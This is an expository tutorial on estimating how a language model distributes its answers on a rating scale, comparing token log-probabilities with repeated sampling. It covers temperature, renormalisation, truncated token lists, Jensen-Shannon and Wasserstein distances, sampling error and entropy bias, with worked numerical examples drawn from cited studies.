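# Measuring how a language model distributes its answers on a rating scale: token log-probabilities and repeated sampling

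## What a rating distribution is and how a language model produces one

A language model's rating distribution is the set of probabilities with which it gives each answer on a rating scale. The usual scale is a Likert scale, an ordered set of answer options such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some researchers ask a model for ratings to grade essays or the output of other models, some to study the model's political or ethical leanings, and some because they hope to use it in place of human survey respondents. They learn little from a single answer, because the same model can answer the same question with a 4 one time and a 2 the next.

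Averaging many answers also loses information. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026), models rated how far they would endorse government actions that restrict a human right, from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). On this scale, a model that always answers 3 has the same mean as one that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half, even though the second model never gives a neutral answer. The paper gives this reason for comparing whole distributions.

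There are two ways to measure the distribution. The log-probability method uses a single request to get the probabilities that the model assigns to the rating tokens, here the digits "1" to "5". Repeated sampling sends the same prompt many times independently and uses the share of each rating as its estimated probability. Samway and colleagues used token probabilities where they could get them and elsewhere drew ten answers at temperature 1. Substituting one method for the other assumes that both measure the same thing. In the simplest case they do, because of how a model generates text.

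### Tokens, logits and temperature

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and digits, each with a numerical ID in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set out the steps. The network first maps each token of the prompt to a vector, a point in a high-dimensional space. A stack of processing blocks (the transformer) then revises these vectors again and again, so that each comes to reflect the tokens around it. A final linear layer turns the result into one real number per vocabulary token, the logit. A higher logit means a likelier next token, but logits can be negative and have no fixed sum. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

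$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive and preserves the order of the logits, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

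The user chooses the temperature, $T$. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower one sharpens it, and a higher one flattens it. As $T$ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most likely token, and as $T$ grows without bound, every token becomes equally likely (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*). For example, suppose a model's logits for the ratings 1 to 5 are 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.3 and 1.1, and all other tokens have negligible probability.

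| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 12.6% | 76.5% | 6.9% | 3.86 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% | 49.8% | 15.0% | 3.60 |
| 2 | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.6% | 33.9% | 18.6% | 3.34 |

Setting the temperature to $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out that on an ordered scale this changes the mean as well as the spread, as the last column shows. Raising the temperature to get more varied answers also tends to pull the mean towards the middle of the scale, while lowering it concentrates the answers on the most common rating.

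Software usually reports a token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of its probability, because multiplying the probabilities of many tokens produces numbers so small that a computer rounds them to zero. Exponentiating a log-probability recovers the probability, so a log-probability of −0.69 corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

### Why the two methods should agree

Suppose the prompt asks for a digit and nothing else, so that the rating is the first token the model produces. Each request at temperature 1 then returns rating $k$ with probability $p_k$, the same probability that the log-probability method measures. If the requests are independent, the law of large numbers implies that the share of answers equal to $k$ converges on $p_k$ as the number of requests grows. Keeling and Street state this result for single-token responses in general. In the worked example, a thousand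 requests should return roughly 498 fours and 50 ones, with some sampling error.

The argument is short, but it has conditions, and most of the practical trouble comes from breaking one of them.

*Before and After Temperature* (2026) distinguishes the distribution implied by the raw logits, softmax of $z$, from the one the software samples from, softmax of $z/T$. Unless every logit is equal, the two match only at $T = 1$. In the example, the raw probability of rating 4 is 49.8%, but sampling at temperature 0.5 gives a 4 about 76.5% of the time, even though both measurements are correct.

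Sampling can recover the full distribution only if nothing truncates it. Many systems offer top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the example model keeps the ratings 4, 3, 5 and 2, which together hold 95% of the probability, and never produces rating 1, however many samples are drawn. Setting the threshold to 1 turns truncation off. Keeling and Street recommend combining that setting with the temperature used in training, typically 1, because the answers then follow the probabilities the model learned. At any other temperature, the answers also reflect the user's choice of setting.

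The rating must also be a single token and come first in the response. If a model's vocabulary splits "10" into "1" and "0", then on a ten-point scale the probability of the token "1" covers both the rating 1 and the start of the rating 10. Separating them requires multiplying the probability of "1" by the probability of "0" given "1". For ratings with decimal places, the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially, and *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a practical guide to collecting word ratings from models, advises against using log-probabilities for such ratings. If a model writes out reasoning before its rating, the probabilities at the rating token depend on the reasoning in that run, so they don't give the distribution of ratings across runs.

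Language models also give a little probability to tokens that are not ratings. Researchers usually renormalise by dividing the probability of each valid rating by the sum of those probabilities. If a provider reports only the top k most likely tokens, however, some ratings may be missing.

### What the distribution describes

When the conditions hold, either method recovers the model's behaviour under one prompt, which can differ from its behaviour under another. Park and colleagues ran 14 psychology surveys on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model since superseded, with about 1,000 runs each at temperature 1. Six of the studies could not be analysed as planned because almost every run gave the same answer to a key question. In one of them, the model identified itself as a political conservative in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, it identified itself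 as a liberal in 99.3% of runs. Sampling error is tiny in both cases, so each distribution is accurate for its own prompt, but neither establishes the model's politics, if it has any.

A common further step is to read the probabilities as the model's confidence. On this reading, a model that puts 70% on "Yes" when asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is 70% sure that he did. Keeling and Street examine what would justify the step. Confidence attaches to propositions, they argue, while output probabilities attach to tokens, so a "bridge principle" has to connect them, and each candidate they try breaks down:

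- Equate confidence with the probability of the token "Yes". This ignores "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", which affirm the same proposition.
- Add up all the affirmative tokens. Some probability still goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no fall short of 1.
- Divide the affirmative total by the total for affirmations and denials together. This discards "probably" and "perhaps", which do express an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to merge 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably" into one number.

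A principle that solved all these problems would still have to account for differences in wording, because "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can yield different probabilities.

A Likert scale removes part of the difficulty by restricting the answers to a handful of digits, so synonyms matter less. But the problem of "probably" remains in another form. A rating of 4 already expresses a degree of agreement, and a 60% probability of answering 4 is a second quantity on top of it. A model that splits evenly between 3 and 5 may be less sure than one that always answers 4, or it may agree just as much and express it less consistently. We can't tell which from the distribution alone, and repeated sampling doesn't avoid the question. Keeling and Street allow that answer frequencies might track a model's confidence once the effects of temperature and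 truncation are removed, but they find no known mechanism that would guarantee it, and they regard the evidence that models have degrees of confidence at all as inconclusive.

Wagner and Abend (2025) raise a different objection in *Express Your Doubts*. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a predictor that aims only to be right as often as possible should answer "heads" every time, and it would be wrong to call it overconfident. Instruction-tuned models are trained to give good responses, so a sharp distribution may be what successful training produces, whatever the underlying uncertainty. On this view, many reports of poor calibration in the literature rest on a category error, and a researcher who wants a probability should ask the model to write one out. The argument describes an ideal responder, and how far training has moved a given model toward that ideal is an empirical question.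 Wagner and Abend also concede that the probabilities models write out are often poorly calibrated, though they cite evidence that token probabilities are worse.

Treating the distribution as the spread of opinion in a population requires a further argument. Text is a skewed sample of what people think, because people write more about the unusual and some groups write more than others. Later training also affects the spread. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found that the spread of answers from base models, which are trained only to predict text, was closer to human survey results than the spread from the same models after further training as assistants.

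### Measuring the difference between two distributions

Comparing the two methods' results with each other, or either result with human answers, means measuring the distance between two distributions. Published studies mainly use two measures.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average. For distributions $P$ and $Q$, let $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

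where a rating with probability zero contributes nothing to its sum. Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure that becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero to an option that the other allows. That happens constantly with sampled answers, because a rare rating may never turn up. Comparing with the average avoids the problem: $M_i$ is positive wherever $P_i$ or $Q_i$ is. The result is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 when they have no option in common.

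The measure does not depend on the order of the options. Suppose a reference group always answers 4, and a model answers 4 in 70% of cases and 5 in the other 30%. The divergence is 0.17. It would still be 0.17 if the model answered 1 (strongly disagree) instead of 5 (strongly agree) in that 30%.

Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, tells these cases apart. It is the least amount of work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting the probability moved times the distance it travels along the scale. On a scale with $K$ options at positions $a_1 < \dots < a_K$, as *ChronoCulture* (2026) sets it out, the calculation needs only the cumulative distributions $F_P$ and $F_Q$, which give the probability of each rating or any lower one:

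$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \left|F_P(a_j) - F_Q(a_j)\right|\,(a_{j+1}-a_j)$$

Moving 30% of the answers from 4 to 5 gives a distance of 0.3, and moving them from 4 to 1 gives 0.9. The model that always answers 3 and the model that splits its answers evenly between 1 and 5 have the same mean, but the distance between them is 2. Dividing the distance by the length of the scale, $a_K - a_1$, puts it between 0 and 1 and makes scales of different lengths comparable.

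This makes Wasserstein distance the better default for Likert questions, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it instead of Jensen-Shannon divergence for that reason. However, researchers have to decide how far apart the options are. They usually assume equal steps, so that "agree" is as far from "neutral" as from "strongly agree". Refusals and other answers outside the order have no position on the scale, so *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance for the substantive answers and a Jensen-Shannon measure for the full set including refusals.

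Published figures with the same name may not be comparable. Some papers report the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) abbreviates this distance to "JSD", while *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses "JSD" for the divergence. The divergence of 0.17 above is equivalent to a distance of 0.41. Wasserstein figures also vary between papers. Grief-Albert and colleagues do not divide by the length of the scale, so the largest possible value on their four-option questions is 3.

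## Calculating the distribution from token log-probabilities

The log-probability method needs one request and a few lines of arithmetic. It has no sampling error, so the same prompt gives the same figures every time, apart from small numerical differences on hosted models. Errors can still arise if researchers miss tokens that state a rating, count tokens that don't, or overlook the probability that the model gives to answers other than a rating.

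### From the prompt to the distribution

The prompt has to get the model to give the rating as its next token. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, rate statements about a whistleblower's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Their prompt describes the case and the scale, adds the instruction "Answer with a single number from 1 to 6 and nothing else", gives the statement, and ends with "Answer:". Vaguer wording can lead the model to write other text before the number. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, this happened for many words when the prompt was a bare request to rate a word's familiarity and return a number, and that prompt gave the worst estimates of any tried. Any reasoning mode also has to be off, because otherwise the first token belongs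 to the reasoning trace.

Models trained only to predict text need a different prompt. For that version of Gemma, Wu and Shi removed the instruction, included four example ratings and added a space at the end of the prompt. The model writes a space before a digit as a separate token, so without the added space the digit would come one position later.

The researcher then requests the log-probabilities of the first output token, with as many alternatives as the provider allows. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, set the temperature to 1 so that the returned values would match the unscaled distribution. The norming guide instead recommends temperature 0, which works only if the software reports probabilities calculated before it applies the temperature. To check this, the researcher can send the same prompt at two temperatures. If the log-probabilities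 change, the software has already applied the temperature, and raising each rating's probability to the power $T$ and renormalising undoes the scaling, as long as $T$ is above 0.

Next comes the collection of token forms. Many vocabularies contain both "4" and " 4", with a leading space, as separate tokens with separate probabilities. Wu and Shi add up every token that decodes to a given digit. If $V_k$ is the set of tokens that state rating $k$ and $q(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, then

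$$p_k = \sum_{v \in V_k} q(v), \qquad M = \sum_k p_k, \qquad \tilde p_k = \frac{p_k}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the total probability of all valid ratings, $\tilde p_k$ is the renormalised probability, and $1 - M$ is the leftover mass. The log-probabilities have to be exponentiated before they are summed, because adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities.

Suppose a model returns these values for a five-point item:

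| Rating | Log-probability | Probability | Renormalised | Rescaled to temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.963 | 0.0190 | 0.02 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | −2.577 | 0.0760 | 0.08 | 0.0172 |
| 3 | −1.948 | 0.1425 | 0.15 | 0.0605 |
| 4 | −0.673 for "4", −4.382 for " 4" | 0.5225 | 0.55 | 0.8136 |
| 5 | −1.661 | 0.1900 | 0.20 | 0.1076 |
| Total | | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The two forms of the 4 have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.0125, which add up to 0.5225. The five ratings together hold 0.95, so the leftover mass is 0.05, and dividing by 0.95 gives the fourth column. The mean rating is

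$$\mu = \sum_k k\,\tilde p_k = 0.02 + 0.16 + 0.45 + 2.20 + 1.00 = 3.83$$

and the standard deviation, the square root of $\sum_k (k-\mu)^2\,\tilde p_k$, is 0.91.

The results should include the leftover mass because it can reveal a common programming error. Code that strips spaces and stores one value per digit can overwrite the 0.51 for "4" with the 0.0125 for " 4". The mean then falls to 3.63, which looks plausible, but the leftover mass jumps from 0.05 to 0.56. Matching too loosely causes the opposite error, counting too much probability. For example, a rule that accepts every token beginning with "1" also counts "10", "100" and "1st" if the vocabulary contains them.

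Squaring each renormalised probability and dividing by the sum of the squares, 0.3718, rescales the result to temperature 0.5. The probability of rating 4 rises from 55% to 81%, the mean rises from 3.83 to 4.01, and the standard deviation falls from 0.91 to 0.50. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) point out in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* that the temperature formula works on log-probabilities as it does on logits, because the two differ by a constant that cancels. One request is therefore enough to calculate the rating distribution at any temperature.

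This arithmetic covers only the ratings, whereas sampling software rescales the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. The difference is small at low temperatures but can be large at high ones. If the leftover 0.05 consists of 500 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each, then at temperature 2 those tokens take about 72% of the total, so most sampled answers are not ratings. The distribution rescaled over the ratings alone still describes the answers that are ratings.

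Before their analysis, Wu and Shi checked that their prompt measured agreement. The model gave a mean rating of 4.90 to "Dr Bauer is a physician", which was true in the scenario, and 1.00 to "Dr Bauer is a fish". This check takes two requests, and a prompt that produces similar ratings for two such statements is not worth using.

Researchers often repeat the procedure with several wordings or option orders and average the distributions, but averaging can create a pattern that no single prompt produced. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven moral principles, six levels of severity and both orders of presentation. After they averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair of principles, four of the models appeared to rank the principles consistently, but three of those rankings matched none of the 12 separate sets of choices. The distribution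 for each prompt is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

### What renormalisation hides

Renormalised probabilities show how likely each rating is if the model gives one, but not how likely the model is to give a rating at all. If every rating's raw probability in the worked example were divided by 25, the ratings would total 0.038. The other 0.962 might go to "I", the start of "I can't rate this statement". Renormalising would still produce the same distribution as before, with the same mean of 3.83. Repeated sampling would reveal the difference, because about 96 answers in 100 would be refusals.

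Some implementations never compute the leftover mass. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, apply the softmax function to the logits of the option labels alone, much as Samway and colleagues do with the digits 1 to 5. The result equals the renormalised distribution, because the full softmax divides every token by the same number and that number cancels:

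$$\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in \text{ratings}} e^{z_j}} = \frac{p_k}{M}$$

But $M$ drops out of the calculation. Huang and colleagues then train models so that this restricted distribution matches survey data. This training rewards the right proportions among the labels but doesn't directly push the model to answer with a label, so $M$ still needs checking afterwards.

Sometimes the answer options receive nearly all of the probability. Wasson and colleagues report that the two answer labels in their study had an average total probability of 0.9999 for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, 0.989 for Gemini and 0.984 for Llama 4. They also checked Gemini's alternative answers and found that tokens such as "Both" and "Neither" never exceeded 0.074%. In Wu and Shi's preliminary check, the ratings received all of the probability in the instruction-tuned model and 0.73 to 0.91 in the text-prediction version.

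The total probability of the digits can drop abruptly after a small change to the prompt. In some variants of their scenario, Wu and Shi added a sentence stating the whistleblower's motive. When he reported to the authorities and his stated motive was to protect the patients, the total probability of the digits was 0 for all 600 prompts, in the pilot and again in the main run. The same sentence caused no such failure when he reported inside the clinic or to a newspaper. An analysis that only renormalised the digit probabilities would have turned whatever tiny values remained into 600 ordinary-looking ratings.

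The usual safeguard is to set a minimum for $M$. Wu and Shi decided in advance to exclude any rating with $M$ below 0.20. The scoring code in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a study in which one model grades another's answers from 0 to 100, returns no score when $M$ is below 0.25. Both cut-offs are lenient, since they accept distributions that describe only a fifth or a quarter of the model's behaviour. Cut-offs also change the sample. Questions that provoke refusals are the most likely to be excluded, so the average describes the questions that the model answered. Reporting $M$ for every item lets readers see both problems.

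It also helps to look at which tokens make up the leftover mass. "I" may begin a refusal. "The" or "My" may begin a sentence that states a rating a few words later, in which case the first token can misrepresent the written answer. Separate experiments have examined this problem. "Neither" may be a substantive answer that the scale didn't allow. The same probability on any of these tokens lowers $M$ by the same amount, but the three cases call for different remedies.

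Skipping the division creates a different error. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) prints its grading model's score as the sum of each number from 0 to 100 times its token probability, without dividing by the total. Any probability on other tokens then counts as a rating of zero. The worked example would have a mean of 3.64 instead of 3.83. The error can be much larger on a 0–100 scale. If a grader puts half its probability on 90 and half on refusal tokens, the score is 45 instead of 90. *Inoculation Prompting* classes answers with an alignment score below 50 as misaligned, so under its rule, skipping the division would make this answer count as misaligned.

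### Ratings that take more than one token

Whether a rating is a single token depends on the model's vocabulary. According to the norming guide, GPT-4o has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its ratings on a 0–100 scale need no special treatment. Other vocabularies split numbers into digits.

On a ten-point scale, the two ratings that begin with "1" then have these probabilities:

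$$P(\text{rating } 10) = P(\text{“1”})\;P(\text{“0”}\mid\text{“1”})$$
$$P(\text{rating } 1) = P(\text{“1”})\;P(\text{end of answer}\mid\text{“1”})$$

The second factors come from another request, in which the model's reply already starts with "1". Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.12, and after it the model writes "0" 75% of the time and stops 25% of the time. Rating 10 then has a probability of 0.09 and rating 1 has 0.03. Reading only the first token would put the whole 0.12 on rating 1. If the remaining 0.88 has an average rating of 8, that mistake lowers the mean from 7.97 to 7.16.

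A 0–100 scale takes 11 requests if each digit is a separate token: one for the first digit, nine for what follows each digit from 1 to 9, and one for what follows "10". Skipping unlikely branches reduces the number of requests and causes an error of known size. For example, if "2" has a probability of 0.001 as the first digit, the answers 2 and 20 to 29 have a combined probability of at most 0.001.

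If every digit of a decimal rating is a separate token, a scale from 1.00 to 5.00 takes about 50 requests, and a third decimal place raises that to about 450. Asking for decimals may not make the ratings more precise anyway. The norming guide describes a study in which GPT-4o estimated the age at which people learn English words. The model tended to give whole numbers even though the instructions allowed decimals, and it still did so after further training on 2,000 human ratings that contained them. The mean of a five-point distribution can already take values such as 3.83, and when log-probabilities are available, the guide recommends the mean over asking for decimals.

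The same problem is worse with verbal labels. "Strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" usually share their first token, so the probability of that token alone doesn't distinguish one end of the scale from the other. Scoring each label as a whole solves this. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a benchmark that did so with questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The benchmark took the model's likelihood for complete answers such as "very important" and normalised the results into one distribution per question. Most of these studies ask for a digit because numbering the options is simpler.

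### When the provider reports only the most likely tokens

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Commercial providers usually report probabilities for only the $k$ most likely tokens. Wasson and colleagues worked with 5 tokens for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, 8 for Grok and 20 for Gemini. If a rating is not among the reported tokens, its exact probability is unknown, but it cannot be higher than that of the least likely token reported.

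Let $q_{(k)}$ be the smallest reported probability and $S$ the sum of all the reported ones. A missing token can't be likelier than the last one on the list, or it would have taken that place. It also can't exceed the probability that remains for all unreported tokens together. So for a missing rating $m$ with a single token form,

$$0 \le p_m \le \min\left(q_{(k)},\; 1 - S\right)$$

If several ratings or several forms are missing, the limit $q_{(k)}$ applies to each one and the limit $1 - S$ to their sum.

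To see the size of the effect, take the worked example again with one token per rating and a limit of five. Suppose the likeliest token that is not a rating has a probability of 0.025. It takes fifth place and pushes out rating 1, which has 0.019. The reported probabilities add up to 0.956, so the bound for rating 1 is the smaller of 0.025 and 0.044. Researchers can set the missing rating to zero or to the smallest reported value:

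| Treatment of rating 1 | Its share after renormalising | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value (0.019) | 2.0% | 3.83 | 0.91 |
| Zero | 0% | 3.89 | 0.82 |
| Smallest reported value (0.025) | 2.6% | 3.81 | 0.93 |

When a rating is missing from the reported tokens, its true probability lies between zero and the smallest reported probability. Calculating the distribution with each of these values shows how much the missing rating could matter. Using zero always underestimates the tail. Costa and colleagues use the smallest reported value, and they found that the choice made a negligible difference with 20 reported tokens.

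With a short list, however, giving each missing rating the smallest reported value can assign more probability than is left. For example, a model might give ratings 2 to 6 on a seven-point scale probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.14. These fill all five places in the list and add up to 0.99. The rule would assign 0.10 each to ratings 1 and 7, a total of 0.20 when only 0.01 is left. The standard deviation would then be 1.64, although its true value can't be above 1.22. Setting both ratings to zero gives 1.19. Capping the imputed total at $1 - S$ prevents this error.

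Refusals make a short list of tokens less informative because they take up places on it. If all five tokens are ways of beginning a refusal, the researcher learns only an upper limit on the ratings' total probability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports this problem in choosing models to grade answers for signs of misalignment. When a grader mostly refuses, a longer list may still show a readable score among its less likely tokens. The paper counts 20,935 such responses, which would look like complete refusals if only the refusal token were visible.

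### An audit on yes/no verdicts

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) measured how much several of these choices matter. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) solved problems from the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, then answered YES or NO to whether their own solutions were correct. The score for each solution was the total probability of all YES tokens divided by the total probability of all YES and NO tokens, which is the renormalisation above with two options.

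They evaluated the score with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct solution ranks above every incorrect one.

In Gemma 3's vocabulary, 765 tokens match a naive rule that accepts anything beginning with "NO" regardless of capitals and spaces, among them " not" and " November". Replacing this rule with exact matching changed AUROC by at most 0.0011 in the six combinations of model and dataset. Almost none of the stray tokens had any probability when the model was about to give its verdict. Loose matching is riskier with a rating prompt if a stray token is itself a plausible answer, as "10" is when the rule is looking for "1".

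They then simulated a provider that reports only 20 tokens, renormalising over the verdict tokens among those 20 and assigning 0.5 when there were none. The largest change in AUROC was 0.000092. In four of the six combinations, the 20 tokens always included at least one verdict token. In the worst case, they included none for 7 of 4,883 solutions.

The clearest effect came from throwing the probability away. Replacing it with the single verdict, YES or NO, cost between 0.145 and 0.291 in AUROC:

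| Model and dataset | AUROC, single verdict | AUROC, probability of YES | Probabilities at most 0.02 from 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 68% |

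The probabilities add information to the verdict even though between 68% and 96% of them lie close to 0 or 1 (last column). A verdict has only two values, so all solutions with the same verdict are tied. The probabilities break most of those ties, because 0.990 and 0.999 are different scores even though both mean YES, and these small differences near the ends of the range help identify which solutions are wrong. A handful of sampled answers would rarely reveal them, because at either probability, ten samples will most likely all be YES.

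Gulati and Wunder's reassuring result on truncation does not transfer directly to Likert scales. A yes/no question has two options, which normally appear at the top of the list, while a five-point scale needs at least five places. A 0–100 scale needs 101, and a 20-token list can show at most 20 of them. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so truncation could shift every probability without changing it, as long as the order stayed the same. Means and standard deviations depend on the probabilities themselves, and the ratings most likely to drop off the list are often those at the far end of the scale, where a small probability affects both the most.

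## Estimating the distribution from repeated answers

Repeated sampling works with any model that returns text, including models whose token probabilities are unavailable and models that write out reasoning before the rating, but its estimates are subject to sampling error. Samway and colleagues and several others have used ten samples per question. With a sample that small, a rating the model sometimes gives may not appear at all, and two sets of answers from the same model can seem to come from different distributions.

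### From answers to shares

If the requests are independent and the settings stay fixed, the counts $c_1, \dots, c_K$ of each rating among $n$ valid answers follow a multinomial distribution:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_K) = \frac{n!}{c_1!\cdots c_K!}\; p_1^{c_1}\cdots p_K^{c_K}$$

The estimate of $p_k$ is the share $\hat p_k = c_k/n$. It is unbiased, so the average share over many repeats of the whole experiment would approach the true probability.

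Independence means that no request can influence another. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes this as separate calls with "no shared state, conversation history, or seed dependency". Reusing a seed can return the same answer each time, because the seed fixes the random draws. A cache that stores complete responses has the same effect. Some services return several completions for one request, and these still count as independent because none is in the context of another.

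A program then has to extract the rating from the text. A rule that takes the first digit works for "4" but extracts 1 from "On a scale of 1 to 5, I'd say 4". Costa and colleagues required the answer to begin with the rating and parsed only that integer. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) asked for answers in JSON, a structured text format, with one field for the rating.

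Refusals and other invalid answers correspond to the leftover mass. Discarding them, or repeating the identical request until the model gives a rating, has the same effect as renormalisation, so the results should include the number of invalid answers. Refusals also increase the number of requests needed. In the earlier example, where the ratings had a total probability of 0.038, collecting ten valid ratings would take about 263 requests. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which a refusal or a formatting error can be its own category, which gives an estimate of the refusal rate along with the rates of the other categories.

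Retries are harmless when the failure has nothing to do with the rating. A dropped connection, for example, is unlikely to favour one answer over another. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study that simulated shoppers, retried failed calls up to twice. Changing the answer format for the retry is riskier. When Costa and colleagues repeated failed attempts, they allowed answers that did not begin with the rating, so their final data mix two answer formats.

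### The size of the sampling error

The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p_k) = \sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{SD}}{\sqrt n}$$

for a share and for the mean rating, where SD is the standard deviation of a single answer. The distribution from the log-probability example, 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.55 and 0.20 for ratings 1 to 5, has a mean of 3.83 and an SD of 0.91. Sampling from it gives these errors:

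| Samples | Error on the mean | Error on the share of rating 4 | Chance that rating 1 never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 82% |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 13% |
| 330 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

With ten samples, the share of rating 4 can easily come out as 40% or 70% when the true figure is 55%. Rating 1 is usually absent, so a reader could conclude that the model never strongly disagrees.

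Rearranging the formulas shows that an error of $e$ requires $(\mathrm{SD}/e)^2$ samples for the mean and $p(1-p)/e^2$ for a share. In this example, an error of 0.05 on the mean requires about 330 samples. If the SD is unknown, the safe assumption on a five-point scale is the maximum of 2, which occurs when a model splits its answers evenly between 1 and 5. The requirement then rises to 1,600. For a share, the worst case is $p = 0.5$, which requires 100 samples for an error of 0.05 and 2,500 for an error of 0.01. Rare ratings also need many samples. A 95% chance of seeing rating 1 at least once requires 149, and estimating its 2% share with an error of half a percentage point requires 784.

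Choosing the number of repetitions based on how much error is acceptable for the research question is more reliable than judging by eye where the results settle. Researchers often do the latter. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) describes a test in which a model rated a single image 5,000 times. The spread of the average over random subsets fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as theory predicts. The curve looked nearly flat from about 50 runs, and the researchers chose that number. But a $1/\sqrt n$ curve never stops falling, and where it appears to flatten depends on how the graph is drawn. Going from 50 to 200 runs still halves the error. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ran a stability analysis and chose 190 repetitions per prompt, which keeps the error on any share below 0.04.

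### Biases in entropy and divergence

An estimated mean can be too high or too low, so the error shrinks when researchers average over many questions. Some other statistics are wrong in the same direction on every question, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

One is entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

It is 0 when the model always gives the same rating and $\ln K$ when all $K$ ratings are equally likely. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Calculating it from observed shares underestimates it on average, because small samples miss rare ratings and look more concentrated than the distribution they come from. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of the shortfall. Each share varies around $p_k$ with variance $p_k(1-p_k)/n$, and because the entropy function curves downwards, this variation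 lowers the average contribution of rating $k$ by about $(1-p_k)/2n$. Summed over all ratings, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] - H \approx -\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

For five ratings and ten samples, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.2 nats. The example distribution has an entropy of 1.22 nats, and the exact average over all possible samples of ten is 1.01, a shortfall of 0.21. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and it is this close partly by luck, because the next term of the expansion is not small when one rating has a probability of 2%. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) gives an upper bound on the average shortfall that holds at any sample size, $\ln(1 + (K-1)/n)$, which is 0.34 nats here. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found the same underestimation in practice when it grouped language-model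 answers by meaning. If a study finds that models are less varied than people, part of that difference can therefore come from having fewer answers from each model than from the human group.

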